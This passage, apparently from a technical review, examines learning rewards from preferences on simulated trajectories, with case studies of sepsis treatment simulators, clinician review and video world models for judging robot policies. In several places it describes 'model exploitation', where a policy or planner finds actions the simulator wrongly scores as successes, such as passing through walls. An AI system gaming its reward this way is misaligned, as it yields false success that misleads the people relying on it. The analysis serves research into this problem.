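The assumption is less demanding than it sounds, because a correct preference can still be useful when the simulator has predicted the wrong outcome. A user may prefer a clip of a car on the road to a clip of a car on the grass. That preference is correct even if the actions in the first clip would really have put the car on the grass too, and a reward model that scores only the car's position learns nothing false from it. The simulator's error still affects the agent's plans, and the transition term accounts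 for that.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, go further and use no simulator. Their method, EARS, has language models list a few measurable features of an outcome, such as the share of a population in critical condition and the severity of a lockdown. It then draws random totals for each feature and asks which of two sets of totals is better. The researchers acknowledge that many of these outcomes may be physically implausible, but argue that the preferences are still useful. With answers from a known reward function, EARS needed about as few preferences as a method that learned from real trajectories. The argument is convincing for this kind of question, because someone can weigh critical cases against months of lockdown without knowing whether any policy would produce those numbers. In the experiments, the answers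 came from a known reward function or a language model, so the results don't show how well people handle such questions.

A clip of somebody acting is harder to separate from its consequences. Suppose the reward model has to score actions, and an action is worth the average value of what it leads to:

$$R(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\,[r(s')]\qquad\qquad \tilde R(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat T}\,[r(s')]$$

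Here $r(s')$ is the value of the next state, $T$ is the real environment and $\hat T$ is the simulator. The agent needs $R$, but the user sees only the simulator's outcomes, so the user's answers reflect $\tilde R$. This is how the reward model in the earlier example, which scored the grip rather than the cup, learned to score the fast grip higher.

Users can also depart from the assumption because they recognize that the simulator is wrong. If a car takes an icy bend at full speed in a clip and stays on the road, a sensible user may still call the clip unsafe. A reward model that scores pictures will then learn to score a car on the road as unsafe. The answers of the contractors who had to draw 0 for any unreadable frame also departed systematically from the true reward.

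A rough version of the missing term is easy to write down. Suppose the answers follow a distorted reward $\tilde R$ that the reward model is able to learn. Suppose also that, for any policy, the distortion changes the average total reward over real trajectories by at most $B$. The loss is then limited by

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;\epsilon_T+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N_p}}+2B$$

where $c$ collects the constants in the reward term. $B$ counts twice because the answers may underrate the best policy by that much and overrate the learned one by the same amount.

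More queries don't reduce $2B$. In the example with a transition term of 10, a $B$ of 4 raises the floor from 10 to 18. Reaching the target of 20 then takes 10,000 preferences instead of 400, and if $B$ is 5 or more, no number of preferences guarantees it. The penalty for reward uncertainty doesn't help, because reward models trained on consistently misleading answers come to make similar predictions. As the answers accumulate, $u_R$ shrinks even though the learned reward is wrong.

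Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove a related result for agents that learn in the real environment. They compare $M$ sources of answers with an ideal judge over $K$ episodes, and write $\omega$ for the most that any source's answer probabilities can deviate from the judge's in total. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm's total loss is at most $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, and they prove that no method can avoid the dependence on $\omega$ in the worst case. If every answer is off by the same amount $b$, then $\omega=bK$, and the limit on the average loss per episode is about

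$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KM}}+b$$

More episodes and more sources shrink the first part but not $b$. A designer who ignores the deviation can do even worse. In a case Shi and colleagues constructed, pooling the answers as if they all came from the ideal judge made the loss grow at least as fast as $\omega\sqrt{K}$, until it was proportional to the number of episodes. They had in mind people with different tastes or expertise, but their result depends only on how far the answers deviate, so it should also apply to false clips.

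More or better recordings could reduce both $B$ and the transition term, because a more accurate simulator produces fewer misleading clips. Sim-OPRL's caution about transitions probably helps too, since it keeps queries away from places where the simulators disagree, but it can't remove clips that all five get wrong in the same way.

Recorded queries avoid false clips. The first version of *Preference Elicitation* (Pace et al., 2024) described recorded queries' insensitivity to the quality of the simulator as an advantage. Which kind of query is better can depend on how many the user will answer. Suppose poor coverage triples the reward term for recorded queries, while imagined queries carry an extra $2B=8$. In the running example, the limits on the loss, apart from the shared transition term, are then $600/\sqrt{N_p}$ for recorded queries and $200/\sqrt{N_p}+8$ for imagined ones. These are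 equal at 2,500 preferences. Imagined queries have the lower limit below that number, and recorded queries have the lower limit above it.

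## Clinicians reading simulated patient histories

Medicine should suit imagined trajectories well, because intensive care doctors know far more about patients than users need to know about apples or racing cars, and nobody would let a half-trained program practise on patients. Pace and colleagues designed Sim-OPRL with medicine in mind, although a program, not a clinician, answered their queries. In other studies, clinicians have read simulated patient histories, which are graphs or tables of measurements and doses over time. The researchers mostly wanted to know whether the simulator was accurate, since they already knew that survival was the better outcome.

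### Two patients from a sepsis simulator

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues used hospital records to train a program that chooses doses of both. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the program from 20,090 intensive care admissions to see whether clinical review could expose its mistakes.

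The simulator in this program was crude by today's standards. It sorted patients into 750 states, moved in four-hour steps and allowed 25 dose combinations. The policy earned 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not.

Ji and colleagues chose cases likely to reveal a fault. They looked for states where the policy recommended much more aggressive treatment than usual and doctors had chosen that treatment at most 1% of the time. They also looked for patients whose simulated outcomes, averaged over five histories, were far better than their real outcomes. They then plotted each patient's five simulated histories against the real measurements and read them alongside the doctors' notes.

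The first patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had nearly stopped both treatments, but the policy restarted them at higher doses, which would probably have increased the risk of fluid in her lungs. Her simulated blood pressure hardly changed after the vasopressors, although these drugs act within half an hour. In two of the five simulated histories, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors. Real patients come off these drugs and stay for monitoring before they leave.

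The second patient's notes described advanced lung cancer, and he had died of respiratory failure. In all five simulated histories, he was alive after 90 days on limited fluids and vasopressors, which do not treat cancer.

A clinician can tell from the simulated history alone that the first patient's discharge is wrong. The second patient's survival looks wrong only to someone who has read his notes, because the simulator's variables did not include his cancer.

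### From an odd discharge to a fault in the data

Two hand-picked cases can't show how common a fault is, so Ji and colleagues checked the whole dataset. Among patients who left intensive care and survived, 4.9% of the recorded histories ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 52.8% of the simulated ones. The four-hour steps may explain how this started, because the records kept only the highest dose in each step. A patient who came off the drug in the first hour and left in the fourth would appear to have left while taking it.

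The early discharges came partly from how Komorowski and colleagues had cut the records. They kept at most 20 four-hour steps per patient and then entered survival or death as the next event, even if the patient was still in intensive care. The simulator's states did not record the step number, so it spread these endings over the whole stay. Suppose every patient remains in one state for all 20 steps. The simulator then gives each step a 5% chance of ending the stay, and predicts that 23% of patients leave within the first 20 hours, although none did.

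The aggressive treatment had a simpler cause, which was a small sample. In the first patient's state, the training records contained only six patients who had received the policy's preferred doses, and all six survived. Of the 161 who received the most common treatment, 148 (92%) survived, so the policy favoured the treatment with the perfect record. But even if both treatments had a 92% survival rate, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time.

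This pattern was common. The 100 states where doctors had chosen the policy's treatment least often had an average of 6.4 examples of that treatment. The most common treatment in 99 of those states involved no vasopressors, yet the policy recommended vasopressors in 87.

Ji and colleagues don't report agreement between reviewers or time per case. Reading a patient's notes must take much longer than comparing two clips of a racing car, but one good objection can lead to a repair that improves thousands of simulated histories. A preference query would have wasted this expertise, because any doctor would prefer the history in which the cancer patient lives to the one in which he dies, even though the history in which he lives is false.

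### Replaying one patient's luck

The simulated histories in *Trajectory Inspection* used fresh random draws, so a patient might do better because of the treatment or by chance. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) had proposed a way to replay a real patient's history under other treatments while keeping the random draws fixed.

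Suppose the simulator gives each possible next state $j$ a probability $p_j$. One way to draw the next state is to add a random number $g_j$ to the logarithm of each probability and take the state with the highest total:

$$S'=\arg\max_j\,(\log p_j+g_j)$$

If the $g_j$ are drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, each state $j$ is selected with probability exactly $p_j$. The $g_j$ represent everything about the patient that the simulator doesn't explain.

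To replay a step, the program draws values of $g_j$ that would have produced the recorded outcome. It then combines the same values with the probabilities under the other treatment and finds the resulting state. The replay follows the real record until the two treatments differ.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of survival with the recorded treatment and 80% with the alternative. If the patient died, a fresh simulation of the alternative gives an 80% chance of survival, but the replay gives 60%, because the death is evidence of bad luck. If the patient survived, the replay gives 100%, because the alternative only improves the odds. Averaged over both outcomes, the replay also gives 80%, so it leaves the policy's overall score unchanged but shows which patients account for the improvement.

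No amount of data can confirm the 60% figure. If changing the treatment redrew each patient's luck at random, the survival rates would still be 50% and 80%, but 80% of the patients who died would have lived under the alternative. Oberst and Sontag rule this out by assuming that an outcome can replace the recorded one only if the new treatment multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. The assumption is reasonable but can't be tested, so they suggest that a doctor compare the replay with the patient's chart, which may contain information the simulator lacks.

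They illustrate this with 1,000 synthetic sepsis patients whose glucose levels and diabetes status they hid from the learned model. The learned policy looked better than the one that had treated the patients in both a simulation and a standard statistical estimate, but it did worse when they ran it. The replays predicted that 10% of the patients, all of whom had died, would probably have lived. In one such case, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five replays ended in discharge.

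Patients in this synthetic hospital are discharged when all four vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped. With glucose hidden, the model learned that stopping treatment usually leads to discharge once the other three are normal. A doctor could catch this mistake because a chart would show the low glucose. But no clinician took part, and Oberst and Sontag looked for the fault themselves in a simulation where they knew what was missing.

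### Six steps out of 6,863

Experts can also check the real records behind a policy's estimated value. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) calculate how much removing each recorded step would change the estimate. They show a clinician any step whose removal changes it by more than 5%, along with the measurements before and after that step.

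The researchers tried this method on intensive care patients with dangerously low blood pressure, and only 6 of 6,863 steps crossed the influence threshold. The step with 29% influence showed a sudden drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. The patient was alert and producing normal amounts of urine, so an intensive care specialist concluded that the reading was a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. In another step, the patient got worse but wasn't treated until the next step, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp. Each step stopped being influential after the researchers corrected its record.

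This uses an expert's time very efficiently when a few odd records distort the estimate. It helps less when a bias is spread over thousands of ordinary records, because removing any one of them changes almost nothing. Gottesman and colleagues treat the absence of influential steps as a sign that an estimate is reliable, but they warn it could still be wrong for other reasons.

### A false effect made of believable histories

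Confounding is a bias of this kind. It arises when something that affects the choice of treatment also affects the outcome. Suppose doctors give a drug mostly to the sickest patients, with these results:

| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, treated | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Severe, untreated | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Mild, treated | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Mild, untreated | 400 | 40 | 10% |

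If the treated and untreated patients within each group are otherwise alike, the drug lowers the death rate in both groups. But if the simulator's data leave out severity, they show 165 deaths among 500 treated patients (33%) and 90 among 500 untreated ones (18%). A policy learned from this simulator withholds the drug. If half of future patients are severe, 30% die under that policy, compared with 22.5% if everyone were treated.

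Ji and colleagues use a similar example of healthy and sick patients to explain how a policy of never treating anyone can look good. They note that some earlier sepsis studies estimated a high value for a policy that used no drugs.

Suppose a clinician reads a simulated history in which a patient recovers without the drug. Nothing in it is impossible, because 410 untreated patients in the records also recovered. In the earlier robot example, a user who watched enough clips might have noticed that too few cups broke. Counting deaths across many histories doesn't help here, because the simulated death rate of 18% is also what the clinician would see among untreated patients on a real ward. The simulator wrongly applies that rate to patients whom doctors would have treated, and the clinician can't detect this from a single history.

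More records don't help either, because they only make the 33% and the 18% more precise. Sim-OPRL's caution would not catch the error, since all its simulators would share it. Its guarantee doesn't apply if severity is missing, because it assumes that the effects of each treatment can be learned from enough records.

A clinician could still expose the problem if asked how doctors decide who gets the drug. The clinician would say that they give it to the sickest patients, and the designer could then add severity to the simulator's variables, provided the records contain it or a good substitute. Showing the clinician the list of variables may therefore be more useful than showing more simulated histories.

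Recent reviews make the same point about newer simulators. *Medical world models* (2026) warns that a model trained naively on records may learn how clinicians treated particular patients rather than how those patients would have responded to other treatments. It calls for tests of the results' sensitivity to bias in treatment choice, and for trials on new patients. *From digital twins to clinically trustworthy twins* adds that accurate predictions alone cannot validate a simulator that compares treatments, because the comparison is a causal claim.

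### High marks from clinicians who often disagree

Simulators have become much larger since the 750-state model. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) presents one pretrained on more than 200 million clinical records, and *EHRWorld* (2026) trains a language model on hospital records to predict how patients respond to treatment over long periods. But most medical world models still learn from records of past care, according to *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), so confounding remains a risk at any size.

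Clinicians tend to find the new simulated histories believable. In *Organ-Agents* (Chang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), 15 critical care physicians each reviewed 30 simulated patients, and the average scores out of 5 were 3.9 for realism and 3.7 for how well the measurements fitted together. In *InterGenEHR+* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), four clinicians rated simulated patients whose blood a machine was oxygenating outside the body. The average scores across ten scenarios and five questions ranged from 3.68 to 4.20.

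The agreement between Yang and colleagues' raters is less reassuring. When two clinicians scored a history on whether it was physiologically possible, they gave the same score in only 38% of comparisons, although their scores were within one point of each other in 93%. Clinicians scoring at random would match about 42% of the time if 13% of scores were 3, 54% were 4 and 33% were 5, a distribution that would fit the reported average and spread. The histories may have been so similar in quality that there were few differences to detect. Even so, the scores are weak evidence that these clinicians could tell a good history from a bad one.

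Agreement seems to depend on how much information the experts have. In *Medical irregular multivariate time series forecasting*, two intensivists agreed on the plausibility of 24 out of 30 explanations for a program's forecasts. They disagreed mostly where measurements were sparse or the patient's condition was changing fast, and a simulator is likely to be less reliable in the same cases. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians judged how realistic simulated patients' replies were in 41 conversations. Their agreement was 0.06 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, rising to 0.48 for definite answers within each physician's area of confidence. A rater who "understands the domain" may therefore need to understand a particular specialty.

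Experts agree more when they have a reference to check a history against. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians reviewed 32 simulated consultations, checking whether each of the patient's statements matched the medical record and sounded realistic. The paper reports strong agreement on both questions. However, matching the record of a real visit doesn't show what another treatment would have done.

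A simulated history can also look more orderly than real data. Yang and colleagues generated patient records for single moments, and the records from one of their models fit the textbook formula for blood oxygen more closely than the real records did, with an average error of 2.23 against 2.72. Real measurements contain noise and recording errors, so a clinician who looks for textbook physiology could trust the artificial record more.

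Predicted outcomes are even harder to judge. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, groups of psychiatrists forecast which patients would go into remission, and their agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Experts who disagree this much about real patients are unlikely to notice when a simulator wrongly predicts that a patient will recover.

Chang and colleagues also tested their simulator on other treatments. They took sepsis patients who had received fluids within an hour of diagnosis and simulated giving the fluids later, and did the reverse for patients treated late. They compared the results with real patients who had similar recorded characteristics and had received fluids at the simulated time. The differences were small, but the matching could not account for anything missing from the records. In the drug example, untreated patients in the simulator and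 the matched real patients would both have an 18% chance of dying, so a simulator that gets the drug's effect backwards would pass this test.

A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides which group each patient is in. Chang and colleagues plan one in which some patients' doctors consult the simulator and others' don't, and will compare survival and length of stay. The trial could detect harm from the simulator's advice even if every simulated history had looked plausible to the doctors.

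## Robot policies judged in generated video and on real robots

Robotics is the best field for testing whether judgements of imagined clips hold in reality, because researchers can reset a robot and its objects and run the same policy again, which they can't do with a patient. Since 2025, several groups have run the same policies on real robots and in learned simulators that generate video, and compared the success rates.

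Most of these policies are neural networks that take camera pictures and a written instruction, such as "put the grapes in the grey box", and output arm movements. In the simulator, the policy receives a generated picture and outputs its next movements, and the simulator then generates the pictures that follow. This repeats until the clip ends. A person or a program then checks whether the robot completed the task.

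### The right order with the wrong rates

Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 50% and 30% of real trials, while their imagined success rates are 95%, 85% and 70%. The order is right, but the weakest policy looks 40 points better than it is. Whether this counts as good agreement depends on the measure:

| Measure | What it checks | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | Whether the policies come in the same order | 1 (perfect) |
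| Pearson correlation | How closely the pairs of rates follow a straight line | 0.97 |
| Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) | How large the real gaps are between policies in the wrong order | 0 (perfect) |
| Mean absolute error | How far the imagined rates are from the real ones | 30 points |

For $n$ policies with real success rates $R_i$, the third measure is

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{the simulator reverses } i \text{ and } j]$$

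If the simulator had swapped the order of the two weaker policies, each would have a violation of 20 points and the strongest would have none, giving an MMRV of 0.13.

A correct ranking is enough to choose which policy to test on hardware first. A high Pearson correlation is more useful, because a few real trials can then correct the scale of the predicted success rates. If a team tested only the best and worst policies on hardware and drew a line through the two results, the line would predict 60% for the middle policy. Its real rate is 50%, so the error would fall from 35 points to 10.

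Neither kind of agreement shows whether any of the policies is good enough to use. If an intact cup is worth +1 and a broken one −5, as in the earlier example, a policy has to succeed more than 83% of the time to be worth running. Two of the three policies exceed that rate in the simulator, but none does on real robots.

### Eight policies in a simulator built on Veo

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) compares imagined results with more than 1,600 real trials. The team fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. The simulator starts from initial images and a series of arm positions, and predicts what four cameras would show.

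The first comparison used eight policies, five tasks for a two-armed robot, and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in another language. People scored each 8-second clip as a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and the relationship between simulated and real success rates was close to linear, but the simulated rates were lower.

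Real success rates are uncertain too. With one trial per scene, the measured success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about 6 points over 80 trials. Two such policies would need to differ by about 16 points before real trials could clearly separate them, though testing both on the same scenes reduces that gap somewhat. Showing that a simulator can rank policies of similar quality would take many more trials.

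The team also edited the starting images to create unfamiliar conditions, then rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For its strongest policy, the simulator predicted that extra soft toys on the table would hurt performance least, a coloured cloth more, and an unfamiliar object to handle most. Results from real trials largely matched these predictions, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. If the correlation was calculated from only the four kinds of change, it is weak evidence, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at 0.86 or higher about 7% of the time.

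The clips also helped explain failures, whereas the success rate alone would not have shown a designer what to fix. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the policy steered the robot towards a banana, which was more familiar from its training.

The same simulator can help find dangerous behaviour. The team generated scenes with hazards and ran the strongest policy in them. In one clip, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop without moving a pair of scissors out of the way. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

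A clip of dangerous behaviour is useful even if the simulator is often wrong, because one careful trial with props can check it. Clips that show no danger are much harder to interpret, since the team did not measure how many real hazards the simulator missed.

### Replaying the same actions

A policy that acts on generated images soon moves differently than it would in reality. An imagined clip and a real recording of the same task may therefore show different actions, which makes it hard to tell whether the simulator predicted the results of those actions correctly. Testing its predictions requires replaying the real robot's actions in the simulator.

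In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) tested their simulator on seven versions of a policy for clearing a table by sorting utensils and rubbish. For each version, they collected real runs, replays of the same actions in the simulator, and simulated runs in which the policy chose its own actions. Trained annotators judged whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and put it in the right place. They were not told which kind of run they were scoring, although they may have recognised generated video by its faults.

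The researchers repeated the test on a reversed task, in which the utensils and the rubbish swapped destinations. The simulator's training data contained no examples of this. They also ran three other simulators for comparison. These are the Pearson correlations between imagined and real success rates:

| Simulator | Usual task, replayed actions | Usual task, policy's own actions | Reversed task, replayed actions | Reversed task, policy's own actions |
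|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 0.878 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.832 |
| IRASim | 0.773 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.663 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | 0.807 | 0.897 | 0.808 | 0.871 |
| SC3-Eval | 0.959 | 0.984 | 0.962 | 0.870 |

On the usual task, SC3-Eval agreed slightly better with reality when the policy chose its own actions than during a replay. Tseng and colleagues explain that errors build up during a replay, whereas a policy that sees the generated pictures can adjust to the errors.

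SC3-Eval's correlation on the reversed task was 0.870, but its MMRV rose from 0.022 to 0.171, which means that each result's worst misordering involved a real gap of 17 points on average. The correlations also combine the three criteria, so if every policy lifts objects more often than it puts them in the right place, a simulator that reproduces only this difference will show some correlation even if it doesn't distinguish between the policies.

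The replays come close to directly testing whether a judgement about an imagined clip holds in reality. A better test would measure how often the same person gives matching judgements of the real and imagined clips of the same actions. No published study appears to have done this.

Comparing success rates can't replace counting the runs in which the replay and the real robot had the same outcome. Suppose a real robot succeeds in the first 50 of 100 runs, but the simulator's replays of those 100 runs show success only in the other 50. Both success rates are 50%, although the simulator was wrong about every run.

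In *DreamTrue* (2026), people scored imagined clips of 240 action sequences whose true outcomes came from a conventional physics simulator with programmed rules of motion. Across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, success rates from the new simulator's clips differed from the true rates by an average of 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for an earlier simulator. Each combination had ten clips on average, so an error of 7.08 points is less than one clip.

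Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, had people judge whether generated clips looked the same as real recordings of the same actions. Three common measures of the difference between two videos correlated only weakly with these judgements, at about 0.4. Average prediction error, which the DROPJ researchers used to decide when they had enough recordings, may therefore miss much of what a viewer would notice. However, the viewers judged only resemblance, not whether the robot had completed its task.

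### Unfamiliar policies looked too good

An experiment in the same paper shows a risk in relying on rank order. Quevedo and colleagues tested the policy OpenVLA, which had produced some of the simulator's training data, and three versions of it with random noise added to the actions. The true rates came from LIBERO, another physics simulator.

| Policy | True success rate | Imagined success rate |
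|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, average over four groups of tasks | 67% | 42% |
| With a little noise (0.1) | 9% | 50% |
| With more noise (0.2) | 6% | 28% |
| With a lot of noise (0.5) | 0% | 12% |

The simulator scored the original policy 16 to 31 points too low, depending on the group of tasks, and scored all the noisy policies too high. Quevedo and colleagues point out that it still ranked both the noisy policies and the four groups of tasks in the right order.

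However, the simulator's ranking is wrong when the original policy is compared with the noisy ones. In generated video, the version with a little noise succeeds 50% of the time and the original 42%, but on real robots the original's success rate is nearly 60 points higher. The estimates from video are too rough for the 8-point difference to mean much, but they still fail to show the large real difference.

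A straight-line correction would also fail here, because a line based on the original policy would raise the noisy policies' imagined rates, which are already too high. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the simulator is more likely to show false successes when the actions are unlike those in its training data. A planner that searches for high scores could easily find such actions, so good agreement on ordinary policies does not rule out model exploitation.

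The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank a version that reaches new states or exploits a fault in the video.

Tests on real robots were more encouraging. *WorldGym*, an extended version of the project by Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, reports that imagined and real success rates correlate highly, and that the simulator preserves the ranking of policies of different sizes and at different stages of training. *WorldEval* (2025) reports a strong correlation in tests that included four publicly available policies. These results are good evidence that simulators can be used to compare existing policies, but a policy trained inside the simulator may behave more like the noisy ones.

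### Which errors help the policy

Simulator errors can make a policy look better or worse. Let $p$ be the real success rate, $f$ the chance that the simulator turns a failure into a success, and $m$ the chance that it turns a success into a failure. The error in the imagined rate is then

$$\text{imagined rate} - p = f(1-p) - mp$$

If $f$ and $m$ are both 0.1, a policy with a real success rate of 10% gains 8 percentage points in the simulator, and one with a real success rate of 90% loses 8. So even a simulator that makes both mistakes at the same rate favours weak policies, because they have more failures that it can turn into successes.

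An object that vanishes from the generated video usually counts against the policy. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that picks up the right object but can't put it down because it has disappeared. A scorer who can answer only "success" or "failure" would count this as the policy's failure. Quevedo, Liang and Yang show a similar case with an orange, and another in which one object turns into another.

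Objects can also appear from nowhere in generated video. The Gemini Robotics Team shows a clip in which this happens while the gripper is handling another object. The effect on the score depends on where the new object appears. A second block could look like a success if it appears in the target bowl, or obstruct the gripper if it appears in the gripper's path.

*DreamTrue* reports that the earlier simulator shows tasks being completed after missed grasps, which favours the policy. A line fitted to that simulator's results maps a real success rate of 10% to an imagined 18%, but 90% to only 91%. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to judge robot policies, also warns that such false successes overstate a policy's real performance.

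As with the floating cup earlier, a viewer who notices the missed grasp can still truthfully answer that the cup is on the table. Catching the fault would require a second question about whether the clip is physically possible.

### Replacing people with programs

Human scoring takes a lot of time. In *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models* (Chen, Leavitt and colleagues, 2026), the video company Runway collected more than 16,000 ratings of 1,450 imagined clips, with about ten people rating each clip. The clips lasted up to 30 seconds, so the raters could have spent up to about 133 hours in total if they watched a clip once for each rating.

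The ratings agreed well with real results. For eight policies from RoboArena, a benchmark of real robot trials, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 and the MMRV was 0.033. The MMRV is an average over all the policies, so a single swapped pair with a real gap of 13 points would also give 0.033. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they interpret it as a negligible worst-case error between any two policies. They do state that their study tests rankings, not absolute success rates.

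Jeon and colleagues used the same benchmark but replaced the people with GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images and text. It scored 4,186 clips, and the correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989. Running the policies and the simulator took 100 hours on an H100 graphics processor. The simulators were different, so this doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better judge than a person. With only eight policies, the 0.95 from Runway is also compatible with a true correlation from about 0.74 to 0.99.

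The scoring method is also meant to keep faults in the video from counting against the policy. The program checks for faults mainly in the view from the robot's wrist, where they are most common, and judges progress from two fixed cameras. It then scores the attempt from 0 to 5, so a robot can get credit for what it did before an object vanished.

*OSCAR* (2026) compares a program with people on the same clips, though the clips are real recordings. GPT-5 matched the human answer on 78 of 100. It recognised about 45 of 50 failures but only 33 of 50 successes. By the formula above, with $f=0.10$ and $m=0.34$, the program's rate for a policy is

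$$q = 0.10 + 0.56\,p$$

This keeps the order but nearly halves the differences. If the program makes the same errors for every policy, solving the equation for $p$ recovers the rate that people would have given.

A judging program that undercounts successes can also hide the fact that a simulator produces too many. In the example with three policies, this program would turn the imagined success rates of 95%, 85% and 70% into about 63%, 58% and 49%. Their average is 57%, close to the real average of 53%, but the weakest policy's rate is still 19 points too high and the strongest policy's rate is now 17 points too low.

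Programs may do worse on generated clips. In *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored generated versions of 100 robot runs, half of which had succeeded in a physics simulator. It recognized 18 of the 50 successes in clips from the paper's own video model and none in clips from an older design. Some of the other successes may never have appeared in the clips, and without human scores for the same clips, it is unclear how much of the error came from the video and how much from the program.

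According to *No Free Checker*, human annotators rate the clips generated in *GigaWorld-1* (2026) on a four-level scale, and a program learns to reproduce their ratings on more clips than people could watch. This uses human time efficiently, but the scale combines the robot's success with the quality of the video, so a low rating alone doesn't show whether to fix the policy or the simulator.

Having a program judge the same clip several times helps only if its errors vary between runs. *World-Gymnast* (2026) uses the majority of five verdicts on each clip when it tests policies in the simulator. A program that finds 66% of successes in a single run, as GPT-5 does, would find 78% with a majority of five if its errors were independent, but still only 66% if it made the same errors every time.

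A stronger program may also see too little of a clip to judge it correctly. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) repeats the WorldGym test with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of GPT-4o, but still shows it only the first, middle and last frames of each 40-step clip. If the gripper misses an object between those frames and the object turns up in the bowl anyway, even a perfect judge would have to call the clip a success.

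### Hundreds of hours of recordings

A pretrained video model has already learned the appearance and movement of many things from ordinary video, but it still needs recordings of robots to learn how an arm responds to commands. SC3-Eval used 381 hours of these recordings, all of one task with 12 kinds of object. GigaWorld-1, which aims to cover many tasks, used more than 12,000 hours. Smaller amounts might have worked in both cases.

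Rahtz and colleagues recorded a comparatively modest 160 person-hours for their arena, but their simulator had to learn only one small game. More data can also bring generated video closer to real video. When Quevedo, Liang and Yang switched to a larger version of one set of robot recordings, one measure of the difference between the two fell by a third.

If a real trial takes two minutes, including resetting the table, the same 381 hours of robot time would be enough for about 11,400 real trials. A simulator built from new recordings saves robot time only if it replaces more trials than that. A simulator is easier to justify when real trials would be dangerous or the recordings already exist. Jeon and colleagues, for example, adapted a video model with 1.3 billion parameters using DROID, an existing collection of robot recordings.

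### Training robots on imagined success

Some groups use imagined results to train policies as well as to test them. World-Gymnast trains a policy on imagined clips judged by a program, then tests the trained policy on real robot arms. Such training risks model exploitation, because the policy learns to repeat whatever earns a reward.

*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by correcting the simulator while the policy learns. The method goes back to a decision in a recorded attempt, simulates what would follow from different actions, and trains the policy to favour the better ones. Meanwhile, a real robot runs the improving policy, and its recordings are used to update the simulator. Luo and colleagues explain that a fixed simulator is not enough because an improving policy moves into the states the simulator models least well.

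On real robots, the method beat its strongest rival by 11 to 12 percentage points in pulling out a block, tossing a ball and playing tabletop curling. Within eight hours of training with one robot, it also surpassed the average human player at tossing and curling. These are good results for transfer, but they don't show whether human feedback on imagined attempts would have transferred to real robots, because the real trials were part of the training and a learned reward model judged the imagined attempts.

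Researchers can use real trials to correct the simulator when a failure means a missed throw. If a failure would injure someone, the simulator would have to be accurate before the policy first acted in the real world, or at least give a reliable warning when it was inaccurate.

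## Asking people whether a clip is physically possible

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) asks which of two imagined clips is more realistic, not which went better, to catch faults such as a floating cup. It uses the answers to correct the simulator instead of training a reward model. This requires no new recordings, which helps where they are expensive or dangerous to make. The method depends on people being able to recognise impossible events, but the paper's experiments did not test this because a program gave all the answers. Studies of artificial video give a rough idea of how well people would do.

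### Faster through the wall

Bhamidipaty and colleagues give the example of two clips of an agent in a maze, with the same start and goal. In one clip the agent walks round a wall and arrives after 7 steps. In the other it passes through the wall and arrives after 3. A user asked which agent did better may choose the second because it arrived sooner. A reward model that scores the agent's moves could then learn to favour walking through walls, which would reinforce model exploitation. If asked which clip is more realistic, the same user may choose the first, because walls are solid.

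Even if the reward model scores only positions and learns nothing false, the planner will still go through the wall because the simulator allows it. People's answers about whether a clip is physically possible can be used to remove this shortcut.

Preferences about realism also change which queries are useful. Sim-OPRL avoids situations where its simulators disagree, while RENEW looks for them, because a preference about realism can show which simulator is right. The designer still needs answers about the task, though, because the fact that walls are solid doesn't determine where an agent should go.

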